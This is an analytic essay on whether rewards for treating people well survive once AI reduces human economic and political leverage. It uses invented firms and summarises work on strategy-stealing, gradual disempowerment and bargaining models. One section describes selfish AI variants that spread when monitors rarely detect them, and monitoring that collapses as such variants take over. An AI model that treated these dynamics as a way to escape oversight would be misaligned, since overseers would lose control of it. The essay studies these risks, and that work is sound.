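# Whether rewards for treating people well survive the loss of human economic and political leverage

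## What human-centered values cost and who pays for them

Companies, governments and others in power often treat people better than they need to. They pay above the going wage, keep a person to review machines' decisions, turn down profitable uses of private data, or fund services for people who will never repay them. This costs money that a less generous competitor can put into growth. People now offset part of this cost by preferring to buy from, work for, lend to or license those whose behavior they approve of. Advanced AI could weaken these rewards. If machines do most of the work, firms sell mainly to other automated firms, and states can fund themselves from what machines produce, then fewer of the people who now reward good conduct will have anything that those in power need.

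Alder and Brook are two invented logistics firms that start at the same size and run on equally capable AI. Each firm's AI does what its owner wants, where an AI's owner is the person, firm or state whose instructions it follows. Alder keeps its promises to retrain every worker displaced by automation, on full pay for a year, and to have a human employee hear the appeal of any customer whose account the AI has closed. Brook does neither. Because of the money it spends and the deals it turns down, Alder grows 1.5 percentage points a year more slowly than it would if it behaved like Brook, before counting any rewards for treating people better.

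Alder calls that loss the *values tax*. It is the growth or resources that an owner gives up through human-centered conduct, compared with a rival who does without it. *Human-centered conduct* means spending resources, or forgoing gains, for the sake of people's welfare, rights or control, beyond what production requires. If retraining paid for itself in better work, any profit-seeking firm would offer it, so there would be no tax.

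Alder also benefits from how it treats people. Some customers choose it because they trust the appeals desk, some skilled workers accept lower pay in exchange for the security, and a city council that dislikes automated warehouses grants Alder a permit it would refuse to Brook. These gains are part of the *legitimacy premium*, which consists of the extra sales, cheaper labor or capital, permissions and cooperation that an owner gains because others regard its conduct as acceptable. Whoever grants a part of the premium is a *payer*. A payer need not benefit from the conduct it rewards. For example, a customer with no connection to the warehouse can still choose Alder because it retrains its workers there.

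Brook stands for the *growth maximizer*, an owner who reinvests everything in gaining more resources and accepts no cost for other values. As long as the premium exceeds the tax, treating people well is profitable, and a well-advised growth maximizer would copy Alder's promises for the money. An outsider might then be unable to tell the two firms apart. The difference shows once the premium falls below the tax, because Brook then drops the promises while Alder keeps paying for them.

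### The strategy-stealing assumption

Capable and obedient AI might close the gap by itself. If Brook finds a faster way to grow, Alder can tell its own AI to do the same. Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems pursue what people want, stated this idea more precisely in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He was considering a contest between people and AI systems with goals of their own. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to shape the long-run future, a group of people of similar size has an analogous strategy that wins a similar amount of "flexible influence", meaning resources and positions that the holder can later use for any purpose. If the assumption also holds between rival owners, those with obedient AI can keep their share of influence whatever their competitors try.

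The name comes from a proof about games such as tic-tac-toe, in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy. Both players would then win, which is impossible.

Jessica Taylor supplied the mathematics behind the AI version in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In a unit-sum game, each player chooses an action and receives a share of a fixed total. No share is negative, and the shares add up to one. The game is symmetric if relabeling the players changes only whose share is whose. Taylor proved that in a symmetric game, a coalition holding at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, for a whole number *k* above one, can secure at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the expected total if it knows its opponents' strategy, whatever the unknown facts about the environment. To illustrate the proof,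 suppose *k* is ten and a rival group holds a tenth of the players. The majority splits into nine groups of the rival's size, and each group independently draws its moves from the rival's strategy. All ten groups then behave alike and, by symmetry, have the same expected share, so the rival can expect no more than a tenth of the total.

The guarantee protects only majorities, so it is narrower than its frequent use in argument suggests. Taylor also built a symmetric game in which players share the prize only if they pick the most popular of many possible actions. A majority that agrees on one action at random will always make it the most popular, and with a hundred possible actions, everyone else together can expect at most 1% of the total. An owner with a minority of the resources therefore has no general assurance of keeping its share. A large majority may also get less than its proportional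 share, since one reader of the post pointed to games in which coalitions of nearly two thirds of the players cannot get more than half. Taylor added that copying a rival's strategy is difficult in practice, because what gains resources for one owner depends on that owner's circumstances. The copier has to adapt the strategy to its own circumstances, and how to do this in general is an open problem.

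Alder's difficulty would remain even if all of these conditions held. Its AI could run Brook's strategy, but that strategy includes dismissing displaced workers without retraining them, which Alder does not want to do. A player in Taylor's game cares only about its share, whereas Alder also cares about how it gets that share. Alder therefore declines the strategy, and the values tax is the gain it gives up by doing so. More obedient AI would not help, because the AI is already obeying Alder when it passes up that gain.

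Christiano set aside most preferences of this kind by proposing to look only at the part of people's preferences that concerns the long term. Anyone who cares less than average about the long run will have less influence over it, which may give AI systems with other goals a one-time advantage but does not change the later competition. Wei Dai, who has written widely on AI alignment, replied in the comments that even a one-time advantage could deprive people of much of what the future might have held.

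For competing owners, it matters a lot whether the loss occurs only once. If Alder gives a tenth of its wealth to displaced workers and then copies Brook in every respect, it stays at 90% of Brook's size permanently. If Alder promises to give money every year, the gap widens for as long as it keeps the promise, because money given away this year also earns nothing next year. Wages, appeals and retraining are recurring costs. Some other values may let an owner grow first and spend later, and those fit Christiano's picture better.

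Wei Dai also objected that an AI that defers to its user's wishes will inherit the user's mistakes, including the failure to understand, and so to copy, a complicated strategy. Christiano replied that he was thinking of broad instructions, such as making money while ensuring that the owner stays in control of the company and its profits. An AI with those instructions can find the complicated strategy itself. The reply seems sound for an owner willing to delegate that much. It helps Alder less, because Alder has promised human review of the AI's decisions, and broad delegation would weaken part of what that promise protects. Christiano also conceded that his post had left out a failure in which people hand their resources to an AI with other goals because it seemed a good idea at the time, and so lose influence without any contest.

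Several exceptions would favor Brook even if Alder spent nothing on people. The real world is not unit-sum, because conflict can destroy resources as well as move them. An owner willing to risk ruin for both sides can therefore extract concessions from a cautious one, who cannot make the same threat without giving up that caution. Brook can also check more easily whether its managers and AI systems are serving its goal, because growth is easier to measure than welfare. Alder has to judge questions such as whether an appeal was fair. Finally, an owner who wants to keep a population alive and sane through a conflict has to use resources to defend it, while an indifferent rival does not.

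### Bostrom's version of the problem

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the underlying pressure in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), fifteen years before Christiano's post. Bostrom considered a future population of intelligent agents, some of them software minds that can copy themselves quickly. Some agents use part of their resources for the things that make life worthwhile, such as play, art, conversation and friendship. Others put everything into work and reproduction. If nothing offsets the difference, the second group makes up a growing share of the population, and the activities that gave the future its value can disappear without anyone attacking them.

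Bostrom allowed for one important exception, which is that a burdensome display can serve as a signal. A peacock's tail, for example, shows that the bird is healthy enough to carry it, and human humor and artistry may come partly from a similar process. Such a display can be worth the burden if it brings mates, allies or trading partners.

Alder's appeals desk could work this way. A firm that planned to close accounts unfairly would face and lose many more appeals, so the desk would cost it more than it costs Alder. Customers can therefore reasonably take the desk as a sign that Alder does not intend to cheat them. The signal has value only while somebody with something to offer is looking for it and has no easier way to learn the same thing. An automated buyer that could inspect Alder's software directly would not need the desk, and might not care about unfair closures at all.

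Where signaling fails, Bostrom argued that under certain conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changes which agents flourish. In this report's terms, some authority would have to compensate agents for the values tax or impose an equal burden on those who avoid it.

### What each payer can withhold

A payer's approval affects an owner's growth when the payer has *leverage*, the ability to withhold something another party needs or to harm that party. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, builds a bargaining model around these two sources of leverage. The model is mainly about AI systems with preferences of their own, but Mohseni notes that if AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, the concepts also apply to bargaining with whoever controls it.

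In the model, bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the parties stopped cooperating (its "disagreement point"). People who would be badly off without a deal may accept poor terms, and an agreement can be peaceful and voluntary while leaving them worse off than if the parties had never met. The model also measures the cost that people can impose as a fraction of what the other side can produce, so a boycott or fine of a given size matters less to an owner whose output has grown tenfold.

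Customers can stop buying from a supplier, which Mohseni counts among the sanctions that can keep a partner behaving well. To do this, they need money to spend, another supplier to go to, and enough information to judge both suppliers by their conduct rather than their advertising.

Workers can withhold their labor and skill by quitting or striking, and people with rare skills can choose their employer partly on principle. Workers can also quietly reward an employer that treats people well by staying longer or accepting lower pay. This leverage lasts only as long as the employer has tasks that its machines cannot do as cheaply.

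Investors who approve of Alder may lend to it at a lower rate or accept a lower return on its shares. They have less influence over the firm if it can pay for its expansion from earnings, or if investors who don't care about its conduct would supply the same money. Unlike workers, investors do not lose their position when machines replace labor, and they may gain from the change.

A state can refuse an AI's owner a license, buy from another supplier, or stop enforcing the owner's property rights. Voters can influence the owner only through officials, so their influence depends on how much officials need votes, taxes and public cooperation. Where the state itself owns the AI, the rewards for treating people well come from its citizens and the workers who run its services, who can withhold obedience, revenue and labor.

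Leverage encourages good conduct only if the payer wants to use it that way. A wealthy investor who is indifferent to Alder's promises adds nothing to the premium, and neither does a displaced worker who admires them but has no money. Those without leverage can still fare well if payers care how they are treated. Hens can't withhold anything from a farmer, but some live in better conditions because shoppers pay more for their eggs. People made unnecessary by automation might rely on payers in the same way, and their treatment would then depend on other people's money and preferences.

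### Premium minus tax

The following formula is a bookkeeping device introduced here to keep leverage and willingness apart. It is not an established economic model.

> premium = sum over payers of (share of what the owner needs that the payer controls) × (proportional gain the payer grants for good conduct)

The gain from each group is expressed as extra yearly growth in the part of the business that group controls. Economists have measured some gains of this sort, but the numbers here are invented. Customers control 60% of what Alder needs and grant a gain of 1.5%, which adds 0.9 percentage points to its yearly growth. Workers control 30% and grant 2%, which adds 0.6 points. State permission adds a flat 0.5 points, since a permit is hard to express as a share, and investors count as zero to keep the sum short. In the second case, automation has cut the customers' share to 20% and the workers'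 share to 5%. Nobody cares less about conduct than before, and the state's contribution is unchanged.

| | Today | Points a year | After automation | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 60% × 1.5% | 0.9 | 20% × 1.5% | 0.3 |
| Workers | 30% × 2% | 0.6 | 5% × 2% | 0.1 |
| State permission | flat | 0.5 | flat | 0.5 |
| Premium | | 2.0 | | 0.9 |
| Values tax | | 1.5 | | 1.5 |
| Premium minus tax | | +0.5 | | −0.6 |

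Today Alder grows half a percentage point a year faster than a Brook that makes no promises. After automation it grows 0.6 points a year slower. If the two firms start at the same size and growth compounds continuously, Alder's size relative to Brook after *t* years is *e*^(−0.006*t*), which is about 74% after 50 years and 55% after a century. Alder may still have grown a great deal, but its relative size matters most where the two firms bid for the same scarce things, such as land, energy, computing power or political favor.

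The result depends on the difference between premium and tax, so a smaller premium does not determine it alone. If the tax fell from 1.5 points to 0.9, perhaps because AI had made retraining and human review cheaper, Alder would keep pace with Brook on the reduced premium. With a tax of 0.5 points, it would pull ahead again. The payers could also close the gap if the remaining customers granted a gain of 4.5% instead of 1.5%, or if the state raised its contribution from 0.5 points to 1.1. An argument that human leverage will decline must therefore also address what happens to the tax and to the generosity of those who still have leverage.

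Adding the entries hides some connections between them. Workers are also customers, so a fall in wages may reduce both entries at once. A state can close a firm altogether, which ends its growth from every other source too, so a flat 0.5 points understates the power of a government willing to do so. The same figure is too high where officials need the firm more than the firm needs them.

Faster growth would shorten the time available to respond. If AI made the whole economy grow ten times as fast, and the gap between the firms' growth rates widened in proportion to 6 percentage points a year, Alder would be 74% of Brook's size after five years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which examines a period when AI greatly accelerates technological progress, warns that trade-offs between safety or ethics and growth could reward the most reckless companies and countries in this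 way. It adds that conscientious actors may lower their own standards to keep up, which a comparison of the firms' sizes would not show. Alder could end its retraining program in the third year and hold its market share, but its displaced workers would then go without retraining, as Brook's already do.

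## The view that the premium disappears with human leverage

Alder lost ground to Brook in the worked example because automation cut the share of its business that customers and workers controlled. Several writers expect a similar change across whole economies, affecting governments as much as firms. In their view, those in power treat ordinary people well mainly because they need them, and advanced AI will end that need.

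### Influence by choice and by necessity

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) traces this argument through the economy, the state and culture. It distinguishes two ways people keep these systems working in their interest. People steer them explicitly when they vote, strike, boycott a company, buy goods that match their values, or refuse to work for an industry they dislike. They also steer them implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human labor and thought. For example, farmers, shippers and baristas supply coffee without anyone having to campaign for it, because coffee drinkers have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work.

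Kulveit and colleagues consider implicit steering the more important of the two, and the easier to overlook because nobody has seen an economy without it. Household spending accounts for about 70% of US output, and workers have received around 60% of that output for over a century. In most production, therefore, people both do the work and want the result.

The legitimacy premium is a form of explicit steering, since payers respond to how an owner behaves. Implicit steering never shows up in the premium, because production itself requires the treatment it secures. If Alder and Brook both need skilled dispatchers, both will train them, and neither gives anything up. Once AI can do the dispatching, Brook will close its training program. If Alder keeps its own open for the sake of the people in it, that spending becomes part of Alder's values tax. Automation can therefore raise the tax while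 lowering the premium, even if Alder's conduct doesn't change. In the earlier example, the tax stayed at 1.5 points throughout. If 0.4 points of former production costs were added to it, then after automation Alder would trail Brook by 1.0 point a year instead of 0.6.

AI labor also weakens explicit steering. Today, a company with a bad reputation may have to pay more for good staff or manage without them, but it could rent capable AI workers as easily as any other company. A strike costs an employer less when machines can take over the work, and households that have lost their wages can less easily afford to let principle guide what they buy. Drago and Laine (2025) add in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays on what happens when people lose their economic usefulness, that the most talented people are often the hardest to win over with money, because many also care about a craft or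 a mission. A company could copy an AI researcher as often as its computing budget allowed, and every copy would work on whatever it was assigned, so the company would no longer have to earn the approval of principled experts.

Managers who dislike these effects may still adopt AI labor because their competitors do. A skilled employee takes years to train, while a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. Employers of people also face minimum wages, safety standards and payroll contributions that have few equivalents for AI. Expectations can speed up the change before AI is ready to do the work. Students who expect AI to take over a profession have less reason to train for it, and employers have less reason to pay for the training. The resulting shortage of skilled people strengthens the case for automation. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on close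 human oversight to fall behind, and Alder's appeals desk makes it one of those firms.

### Growing richer while losing influence

Kulveit and colleagues call the milder form of this loss *relative disempowerment* and the more severe form *absolute disempowerment*. Under relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth, and may gain more through shares or government payments, but they direct a shrinking part of the economy. Under absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich by the usual measures.

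Prosperity could hide a relative loss of leverage. Suppose an economy's output grows twentyfold while household spending doubles, starting from 70% of output. People can buy twice as much as before, but their spending is now only 7% of output. A boycott by every household would once have threatened most of the demand in the economy, but would now threaten a small part of it. Relative disempowerment is therefore enough to shrink the premium, even if nobody becomes poor.

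Absolute disempowerment also requires automated firms to outbid people for things whose supply cannot easily grow, such as land, energy and raw materials. Suppliers might also stop maintaining the infrastructure that people rely on, because serving automated firms pays better. Kulveit and colleagues point out that other goods could become very cheap at the same time, so people might have superb entertainment but struggle to afford a home.

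Changes in culture could also affect the premium by changing how willing payers are to reward good conduct. People learn which conduct deserves a reward partly from news, entertainment and friends. If AI systems write most of what people read and select what each person sees, the owners of those systems may be able to shape the standards by which the public judges them. Kulveit and colleagues note that the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence public attitudes and policy.

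### Why the state may not be able to rescue the economy

Governments depend on their people too. They need taxes from people's work, which gives them a reason to educate workers and keep the economy productive. They also need soldiers and police officers, who can refuse an order or stand aside during an uprising, and citizens who mostly obey the law voluntarily. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to reduce all these needs by generating taxable profits, automating surveillance and weapons, and taking over much of government administration. They see a partial precedent in rentier states, which live mainly on resource income. Elections might continue, but officials would face weaker consequences for neglecting voters or cutting back their rights.

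This dependence matters because the public would naturally turn to the state if markets stopped serving it. Suppose wages collapse and voters persuade the government to tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. Households can then shop at Alder again, which restores some of their leverage over firms. However, they now live on payments from a government that no longer needs taxes from their work. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because the public's economic security now depends on a state that has less reason to serve it.

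They argue that the other remedies have similar weaknesses. Companies that profit from automation can spend some of that money lobbying against limits on it. A government that imposes limits anyway gives up growth and may fall behind governments that don't. The more valuable a forbidden activity is, the more a firm can gain by getting around the rule. All of this can happen without a conspiracy or a disobedient AI, while every system follows its instructions and every firm and official responds to ordinary incentives.

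The argument suggests that a rescue may not last, but doesn't show that it must fail. A government that still answers to its voters could keep up the payments for as long as they insisted on it. Timing therefore matters a great deal. *Position* (2026) accepts the view that governments living on AI revenue lose their incentive to serve citizens, and concludes that they must adopt a "token tax" on AI before this happens.

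### What investing in people returns

Drago and Laine claim that states and companies look after ordinary people because doing so brings a return on investment. People generate taxes or profits, and they can threaten an organization's hold on power through votes or revolt. Technology companies, for example, have offered engineers free meals and laundry service, which might keep an engineer from leaving for a competitor. An employer that no longer needs engineers has no such reason to offer these perks.

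The name *intelligence curse* comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in natural resources to do worse for their ordinary citizens than countries with more varied economies. Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be stronger. Oil runs out, which gives a government some reason to develop its people's skills, whereas AI keeps improving. An oil state also still needs some oil workers, soldiers and officials.

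Schools show how the loss could spread to work that people prefer humans to do. Most parents would probably want a human teacher even if an AI taught better. *The Intelligence Curse* accepts this but raises the question of who would pay the teacher. A government that does not expect to tax the pupils' future earnings gets no financial return from the school, and parents without wages cannot afford the fees. The same problem affects any human service whose customers depend on wages, because without them customers may still prefer a human but cannot pay for one.

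Drago and Laine argue that an automated economy would still have buyers, because states would still want territory and security, and wealthy owners would still have projects, such as settling Mars. Firms would trade land, energy, computing power and robots with each other to serve those goals. Cafés might close for lack of customers while landlords and energy companies prospered. At the extreme, much of the economy could consist of loops of trade that never reach an ordinary consumer.

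Drago and Laine do not claim that incentives decide everything, and they accept that cultures, governments and institutions have a lot of inertia. They give three reasons why states came to care more about their people over the past few centuries: moral and political ideas changed after the Enlightenment, societies became rich enough to help the poor, and states with free and educated populations became more competitive. They expect AI to make helping the poor even more affordable and find its effect on moral ideas hard to predict, but they think it would remove the competitive advantage of a free and educated population.

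One of their examples of the long-run importance of competition is a change in weapons. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of chariot warriors could carry it, and they dominated. Once smiths could work iron, states could arm much larger armies, and power and wealth spread more widely. The example supports the idea that people fare better when rulers need many of them to fight. It provides less evidence about how long customs and laws can survive after that need has gone. A firm or government could keep its commitments for generations before competition eroded them.

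Drago and Laine also consider whether abundance would make the competition harmless. They reply that greed and rivalry have no natural stopping point, and that international tensions have risen despite the world being richer than ever. This gives people a good reason to distrust any arrangement in which they have no power. It gives weaker support for predicting that they will go without, because the cost of keeping everyone comfortable could fall to a tiny share of total output, and a little goodwill might then be enough to cover it. Whether goodwill would last among competing owners is harder to settle by pointing to incentives, and Mohseni's model offers a more precise way to examine this.

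### How much dependence is enough

Mohseni's bargaining model can be used to work out how much owners must need other people before exchange alone protects those people. With obedient AI, the two parties are the owners and everyone else (the public), and they divide one unit of resources. The owners begin with no concern for the public, so they will give it resources only if they gain from doing so.

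Three quantities determine whether they do. The first, θ (theta), is the owners' independence, the fraction of full productivity they would keep without the public's help. It is 0 if they can produce nothing alone and 1 if they lose nothing. The second, x̄ (x-bar), is the share the public must receive to sustain its labor and institutions. The third, *x_h*, is the share it must receive to be as well off as before AI.

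Suppose the owners could produce 100 if they held all the resources and had the public's full help. If θ is 0.7, they could produce 70 alone. When they give the public a share *x*, they keep 100 × (1 − *x*), so cooperation pays for them only if *x* is below 0.3. In general, they will give up less than 1 − θ. The public needs more than *x_h* to come out ahead of its old position, and it needs at least x̄ to be able to help at all. A deal that benefits both sides therefore exists only if

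> θ < 1 − max(x̄, *x_h*)

This condition depends on what share of their output the owners would lose without people, not on how powerful their AI is. If the AI becomes ten times as productive, the owners gain ten times as much from cooperating, but they also produce ten times as much alone, so the comparison stays the same.

AI can also help the public by making each unit of resources more productive. In Mohseni's calculations, a share *x* gives the public a payoff of 1 − *e*^(−*sx*), where *s* measures how productive resources are in its hands. Before AI, the public had all the resources and *s* was 1, so it now needs a share of *x_h* = 1/*s* to match its old payoff. With *s* at 5, the public needs a fifth of the resources, and exchange can work while θ is below 0.8, provided that x̄ is smaller than *x_h*. With *s* at 20, it needs a twentieth, and exchange can work while θ is below 0.95.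 At θ = 1, exchange cannot work at any level of *s*, because every unit the public receives is then a pure loss to the owners.

This is more favorable to the public than the usual picture, in which people become useless. If owners could do 90% as well alone and the public needed only 5% of the resources, there would still be room for a good bargain. The argument that leverage disappears therefore holds only if θ comes very close to 1 or people's needs stay large as a share of the economy.

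People may not get a good bargain even when one is possible. When the owners hold nearly all the bargaining power, perhaps because they can wait longer or act faster, they need to offer the public only enough to keep it working or to make a deal better for it than a breakdown, whichever is more. If a breakdown would halve the public's payoff, and the minimum needed to keep it working is lower still, the owners can push that payoff down to about half its former level. In the model, this can happen even while the owners depend on the public completely.

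In Mohseni's example, the owners' independence and bargaining power both rise while *s* stays at 3. A bargain that keeps the public above its old level remains possible until θ reaches about 0.67, but the actual bargain falls below that level at about 0.34. In a test of 16,384 combinations of values, the condition for a good bargain held in 62% of cases, and exchange alone produced a good bargain in 37%. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and are not estimates of how likely each outcome is.

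Most of this concerns implicit steering. It bears on the premium indirectly, because people who earn a good income can use it to reward firms such as Alder.

### Why being needed is not the same as having leverage

Owners may depend heavily on a kind of work without depending on any particular worker. Suppose a firm would lose $1,000 a week without a driver, but thousands of equally skilled people could do the job and each would otherwise live on $200 a week. A driver who asks for $500 loses the job to someone who asks for $400, and the bidding continues until pay falls close to $200. Mohseni proves more generally that if owners can buy an input from any of several identical groups, each group gets only what it would have had without a deal, however badly the owners need the input.

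The drivers could change this by forming a union that controlled the supply. Competition between firms would also help, since firms bidding for the same workers drive up wages. But competition can't raise the public's share above 1 − θ, which is all its cooperation is worth, because adding employers does not create a need for work that machines do equally well.

The same reasoning limits a common reply from economics. The writer Noah Smith argues that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better than them at every task, because the supply of AI is limited and owners would save it for its most valuable uses. Mohseni accepts that human work could still add something, which would keep θ below 1. But people would keep their old standard of living only if their work were worth more than the share they need and they could stop others from undercutting them.

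Leverage may last longest for those who control computing power and its supply chain. In one of Mohseni's examples, a group making up 5% of the population controls the inputs that AI depends on. That group stays above its pre-AI level without anyone's goodwill until θ passes 0.92. The remaining 95% already need a great deal of goodwill from the other side when θ is 0.5. Mohseni attributes this gap to the assumptions that the majority bargains from a weaker position and would suffer more from a breakdown. If the majority had the small group's values for both, it would need no goodwill when θ is 0.5.

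People may therefore be better off on average even when most are worse off, so an average can hide the loss. Control of a vital input also adds nothing to the premium if those who hold it sell to Brook as readily as to Alder.

### Making owners pay for a breakdown

People whom owners do not need may still be able to harm them. They might seize data centers, block shipments or impose fines. In Mohseni's model, the cost they could impose, as a fraction of what the other side could produce, is γ (gamma). It adds to the leverage that comes from being needed, so owners can accept a bargain that meets the public's needs only if

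> *x_h* < 1 − θ + γ

The sum on the right must also exceed x̄ if the owners still rely on the public's work. With θ at 0.9 and *x_h* at 0.2, the owners' need for that work covers half of the required share, so the public must be able to impose a cost of more than a tenth of output. If the owners stop needing that work entirely, the threshold rises to a fifth. A relationship that rests only on the threat of such costs is no longer a partnership, because the owners would do better if the public did not exist.

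If people can destroy 30 units, γ is 0.3 when output is 100 and 0.03 when output is 1,000. The public needs 0.2 when *s* is 5, so 0.03 is well below what it needs. However, if *s* also rises tenfold, to 50, the public needs only 0.02, and the same threat is still enough. The outcome depends on whether people's needs shrink faster, as a share of output, than the damage they can do. Mohseni assumes, rather than derives from the model, that human power to impose costs declines relative to AI output.

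### When owners who give less spread

The exchange result treats the owners as one party. Alder's problem comes from competing with Brook, and Mohseni's result on selection is closer to that problem. It concerns variants of AI systems, which developers copy, modify and retire. A decent variant leaves people a share *x_a* of its resources and a selfish one leaves them nothing. Each grows in proportion to what it keeps. Monitors catch a selfish variant with probability *q* and then remove a fraction σ (sigma) of its resources. A decent variant keeps 1 − *x_a*, and a selfish one keeps 1 − σ*q* on average, so selfish variants spread if

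> σ × *q* < *x_a*

Suppose decent variants give up a tenth of their resources and a selfish variant loses half of its resources when monitors catch it.

| Chance of detection | Expected loss from sanctions | Selfish variant keeps | Decent variant keeps | Which spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.90 | Decent |
| 15% | 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075 | 0.925 | 0.90 | Selfish |

The penalty and the decent variant's generosity are the same in both cases. Halving the chance of detection is enough to reverse the result.

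Customers who leave count as a sanction because lost business reduces a variant's resources just as a fine does. Applied to firms, the condition compares the premium with the tax using what Brook loses when payers desert it, rather than what Alder gains when they reward it, as in section one. A loss of purchasing power would weaken this penalty. Suppose that people provide 60% of Brook's revenue, that all of them leave if its conduct comes to light, and that the chance of this is 30%. If resources follow revenue, Brook's expected loss is 18%, which is more than the 10% that a decent firm gives up. If automation cuts people's share of revenue to 20%, the expected loss falls to 6% and Brook grows faster than the decent firm, even though its customers are as well informed and as willing to leave as before.

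Detection can also get worse as selfish variants spread. In Mohseni's analysis, this happens because the monitors belong to the population they watch, so fewer of them monitor honestly. With the numbers in the first row of the table, the tipping point is 1 − 0.10/0.15, or one third. Selfish variants die out if they start below that share of the population and take over if they start above it. Among firms, the monitors could be business customers who check their suppliers' conduct. If growth maximizers became a large enough share of those customers, fewer would check, and the premium could collapse quickly after seeming secure for a long time.

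Owners who care about the public are also tempted to let others pay for public benefits, because they are pleased whoever pays. Mohseni shows that if AI systems grow in proportion to what they keep, a single system that has resources and too little concern for people can eventually bring the human share down to *x_h* or below. The exception is when all the systems care equally, because they can then all give the same fraction and none grows faster than the others.

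Mohseni proves these results for AI variants, and they apply only partly to owners. Firms grow by reinvesting their profits, and they copy competitors that grow faster. But an owner might also get ahead through a discovery, a good location or political favor, and a large early lead could protect a generous firm for a long time. States fit the model even less well, because they seldom disappear when they grow more slowly than their neighbors.

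### How much owners would have to care

If the public has lost both kinds of leverage, its position depends on whether the owners care about it. Mohseni represents this with a weight α (alpha), between 0 and 1, for how much the stronger party values other people's welfare relative to its own goal. If the AI systems are independent, α measures how well their aims match people's, and if they are obedient, it measures how much their owners care about everyone else. Solving the technical problem of making AI obey its owner therefore doesn't change how much the owner cares about other people.

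For owners who need nobody and hold all the bargaining power, the public stays above its old level only if α exceeds

> α* = κ / (κ + *s*/*e*)

where κ (kappa) is what the owners' AI can produce for their own goal from each unit of resources. With κ at 100 and *s* at 5, the threshold is about 0.98. If κ rises to 1,000 and *s* stays where it is, the threshold becomes 0.998. The exact figures depend on the units in which the model measures each side's payoff, so only the trend is meaningful. The more an owner can do with a unit of resources, the more the owner has to care in order to leave it to somebody else.

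The trend depends on what owners want. If the value of extra resources to them keeps growing relative to their value to the public, the care required approaches the maximum. A growth maximizer such as Brook meets this condition by definition and has an α of zero. Other owners may have goals they can satisfy, and if *s* rises in step with κ, the threshold does not rise. Mohseni compared the two cases in simulations where owners had high independence, strong bargaining power and much less to fear from a breakdown than the public did. The median threshold was 0.98 when the value of the owners' goals grew with capability and 0.51 when it did not.

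### What the argument takes for granted

Mohseni proves what follows if independence rises, but assumes that it will rise as AI improves. For θ to reach 1, AI would have to do all the work that people do, and robots would have to build and maintain the supply chain for computing. If the economy kept creating new tasks that needed people, they could keep their leverage indefinitely. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption. This objection is stronger against predictions that people will lose all leverage than against the claim that they will lose some. If θ stopped rising at 0.9, a good bargain would still be possible if people needed a twentieth of the resources, but not if they needed a fifth.

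The claim that people end up worse off than before AI also assumes that they would lose something in a breakdown. Owners who could get all they wanted without using anyone else's land, energy or materials might leave the public with its old standard of living. Mohseni accepts this possibility but replies that owners with unlimited goals would want those resources too, and could outbid people for them. Whether the premium survives does not depend on this point, because a public that lived comfortably but had nothing the owners needed would still be unable to reward Alder for its promises.

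Drago and Laine also assume that powerful organizations do not act from goodwill. Mohseni's formula allows for goodwill but can't be used to determine how much of it owners have or whether competition would select against it. The two accounts agree on what happens to owners who have none, regardless of which account describes real owners better.

The most disputable assumption may be that people lose the power to impose costs. Destroying a fixed amount of property matters less as the economy grows, but a 30% tax takes 30% of profits at any scale. Laws could therefore keep γ high, and people might secure such laws more easily while they still have leverage. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, expects people to retain the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Mohseni replies that laws binding a stronger party need an enforcer, so the question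 becomes whether the enforcer cares about the public. With obedient AI, the enforcers would be officials and the systems that follow their orders. A tax would then protect the public only as long as those officials had to answer to voters, even though they no longer needed the voters' work or taxes.

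## The view that ownership, votes and AI representatives preserve the premium

A retired teacher has leverage even though no employer needs her work. She spends a pension from a fund that holds company shares, and she votes. A shop or politician that offends enough people like her will lose sales or votes. Automation might put most of the population in her position without making them powerless. Investment returns would replace wages, elections would still decide who governs, and each person's obedient AI could find out which firms behave well and organize customers against those that don't. Alder's customers would then keep much more of their 60% share of what it needs, and they might reward good conduct more generously than they do now.

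### Income after wages

Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, makes the economic part of this case in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. He accepts that people will stop earning wages, but argues that the income will go to the machines' human owners instead. If workers now receive 60 of every 100 units of income and owners receive 40, full automation gives owners all 100, and humanity as a whole loses nothing. Davidson thinks this holds even if AI systems earn wages. Firms can quickly add computing power and run more copies, so competition would push AI wages down toward the cost of running the AI, and governments could tax anything above that.

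People could keep their place in the new economy without understanding it, because superhuman AI could invest for them. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes a similar argument, in which everyone has an equally good AI adviser and earns the same return, so each person's share of total wealth stays roughly where it was when automation arrived. This would preserve the leverage of someone with a large pension but would not help someone with no savings. The starting shares may also be unusually unequal, because owners of AI companies could gain enormously just before automation arrives.

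Davidson himself expects that only a small fraction of people will own the capital and that economic power will become much more concentrated. He argues against the claim that humanity as a whole would lose its income, but most of Alder's customers could still lose theirs. If a few thousand owners did most of the world's spending, Alder's premium would depend on what they thought of its retraining program.

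Very rich owners would also reinvest most of what they received. That money rewards Alder only if the owners, or fund managers following their instructions, prefer to finance firms that behave well. This part of the premium therefore requires owners who can direct their capital as well as collect income from it.

### Whether owners stay in control

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), Beren Millidge doubts that owning capital will keep humans in power. He compares people living off an AI economy to the landed aristocracy at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled the political system just as factories, canals and railways began to require huge investments. Within one or two centuries they had still lost most of their power, in many countries without violence.

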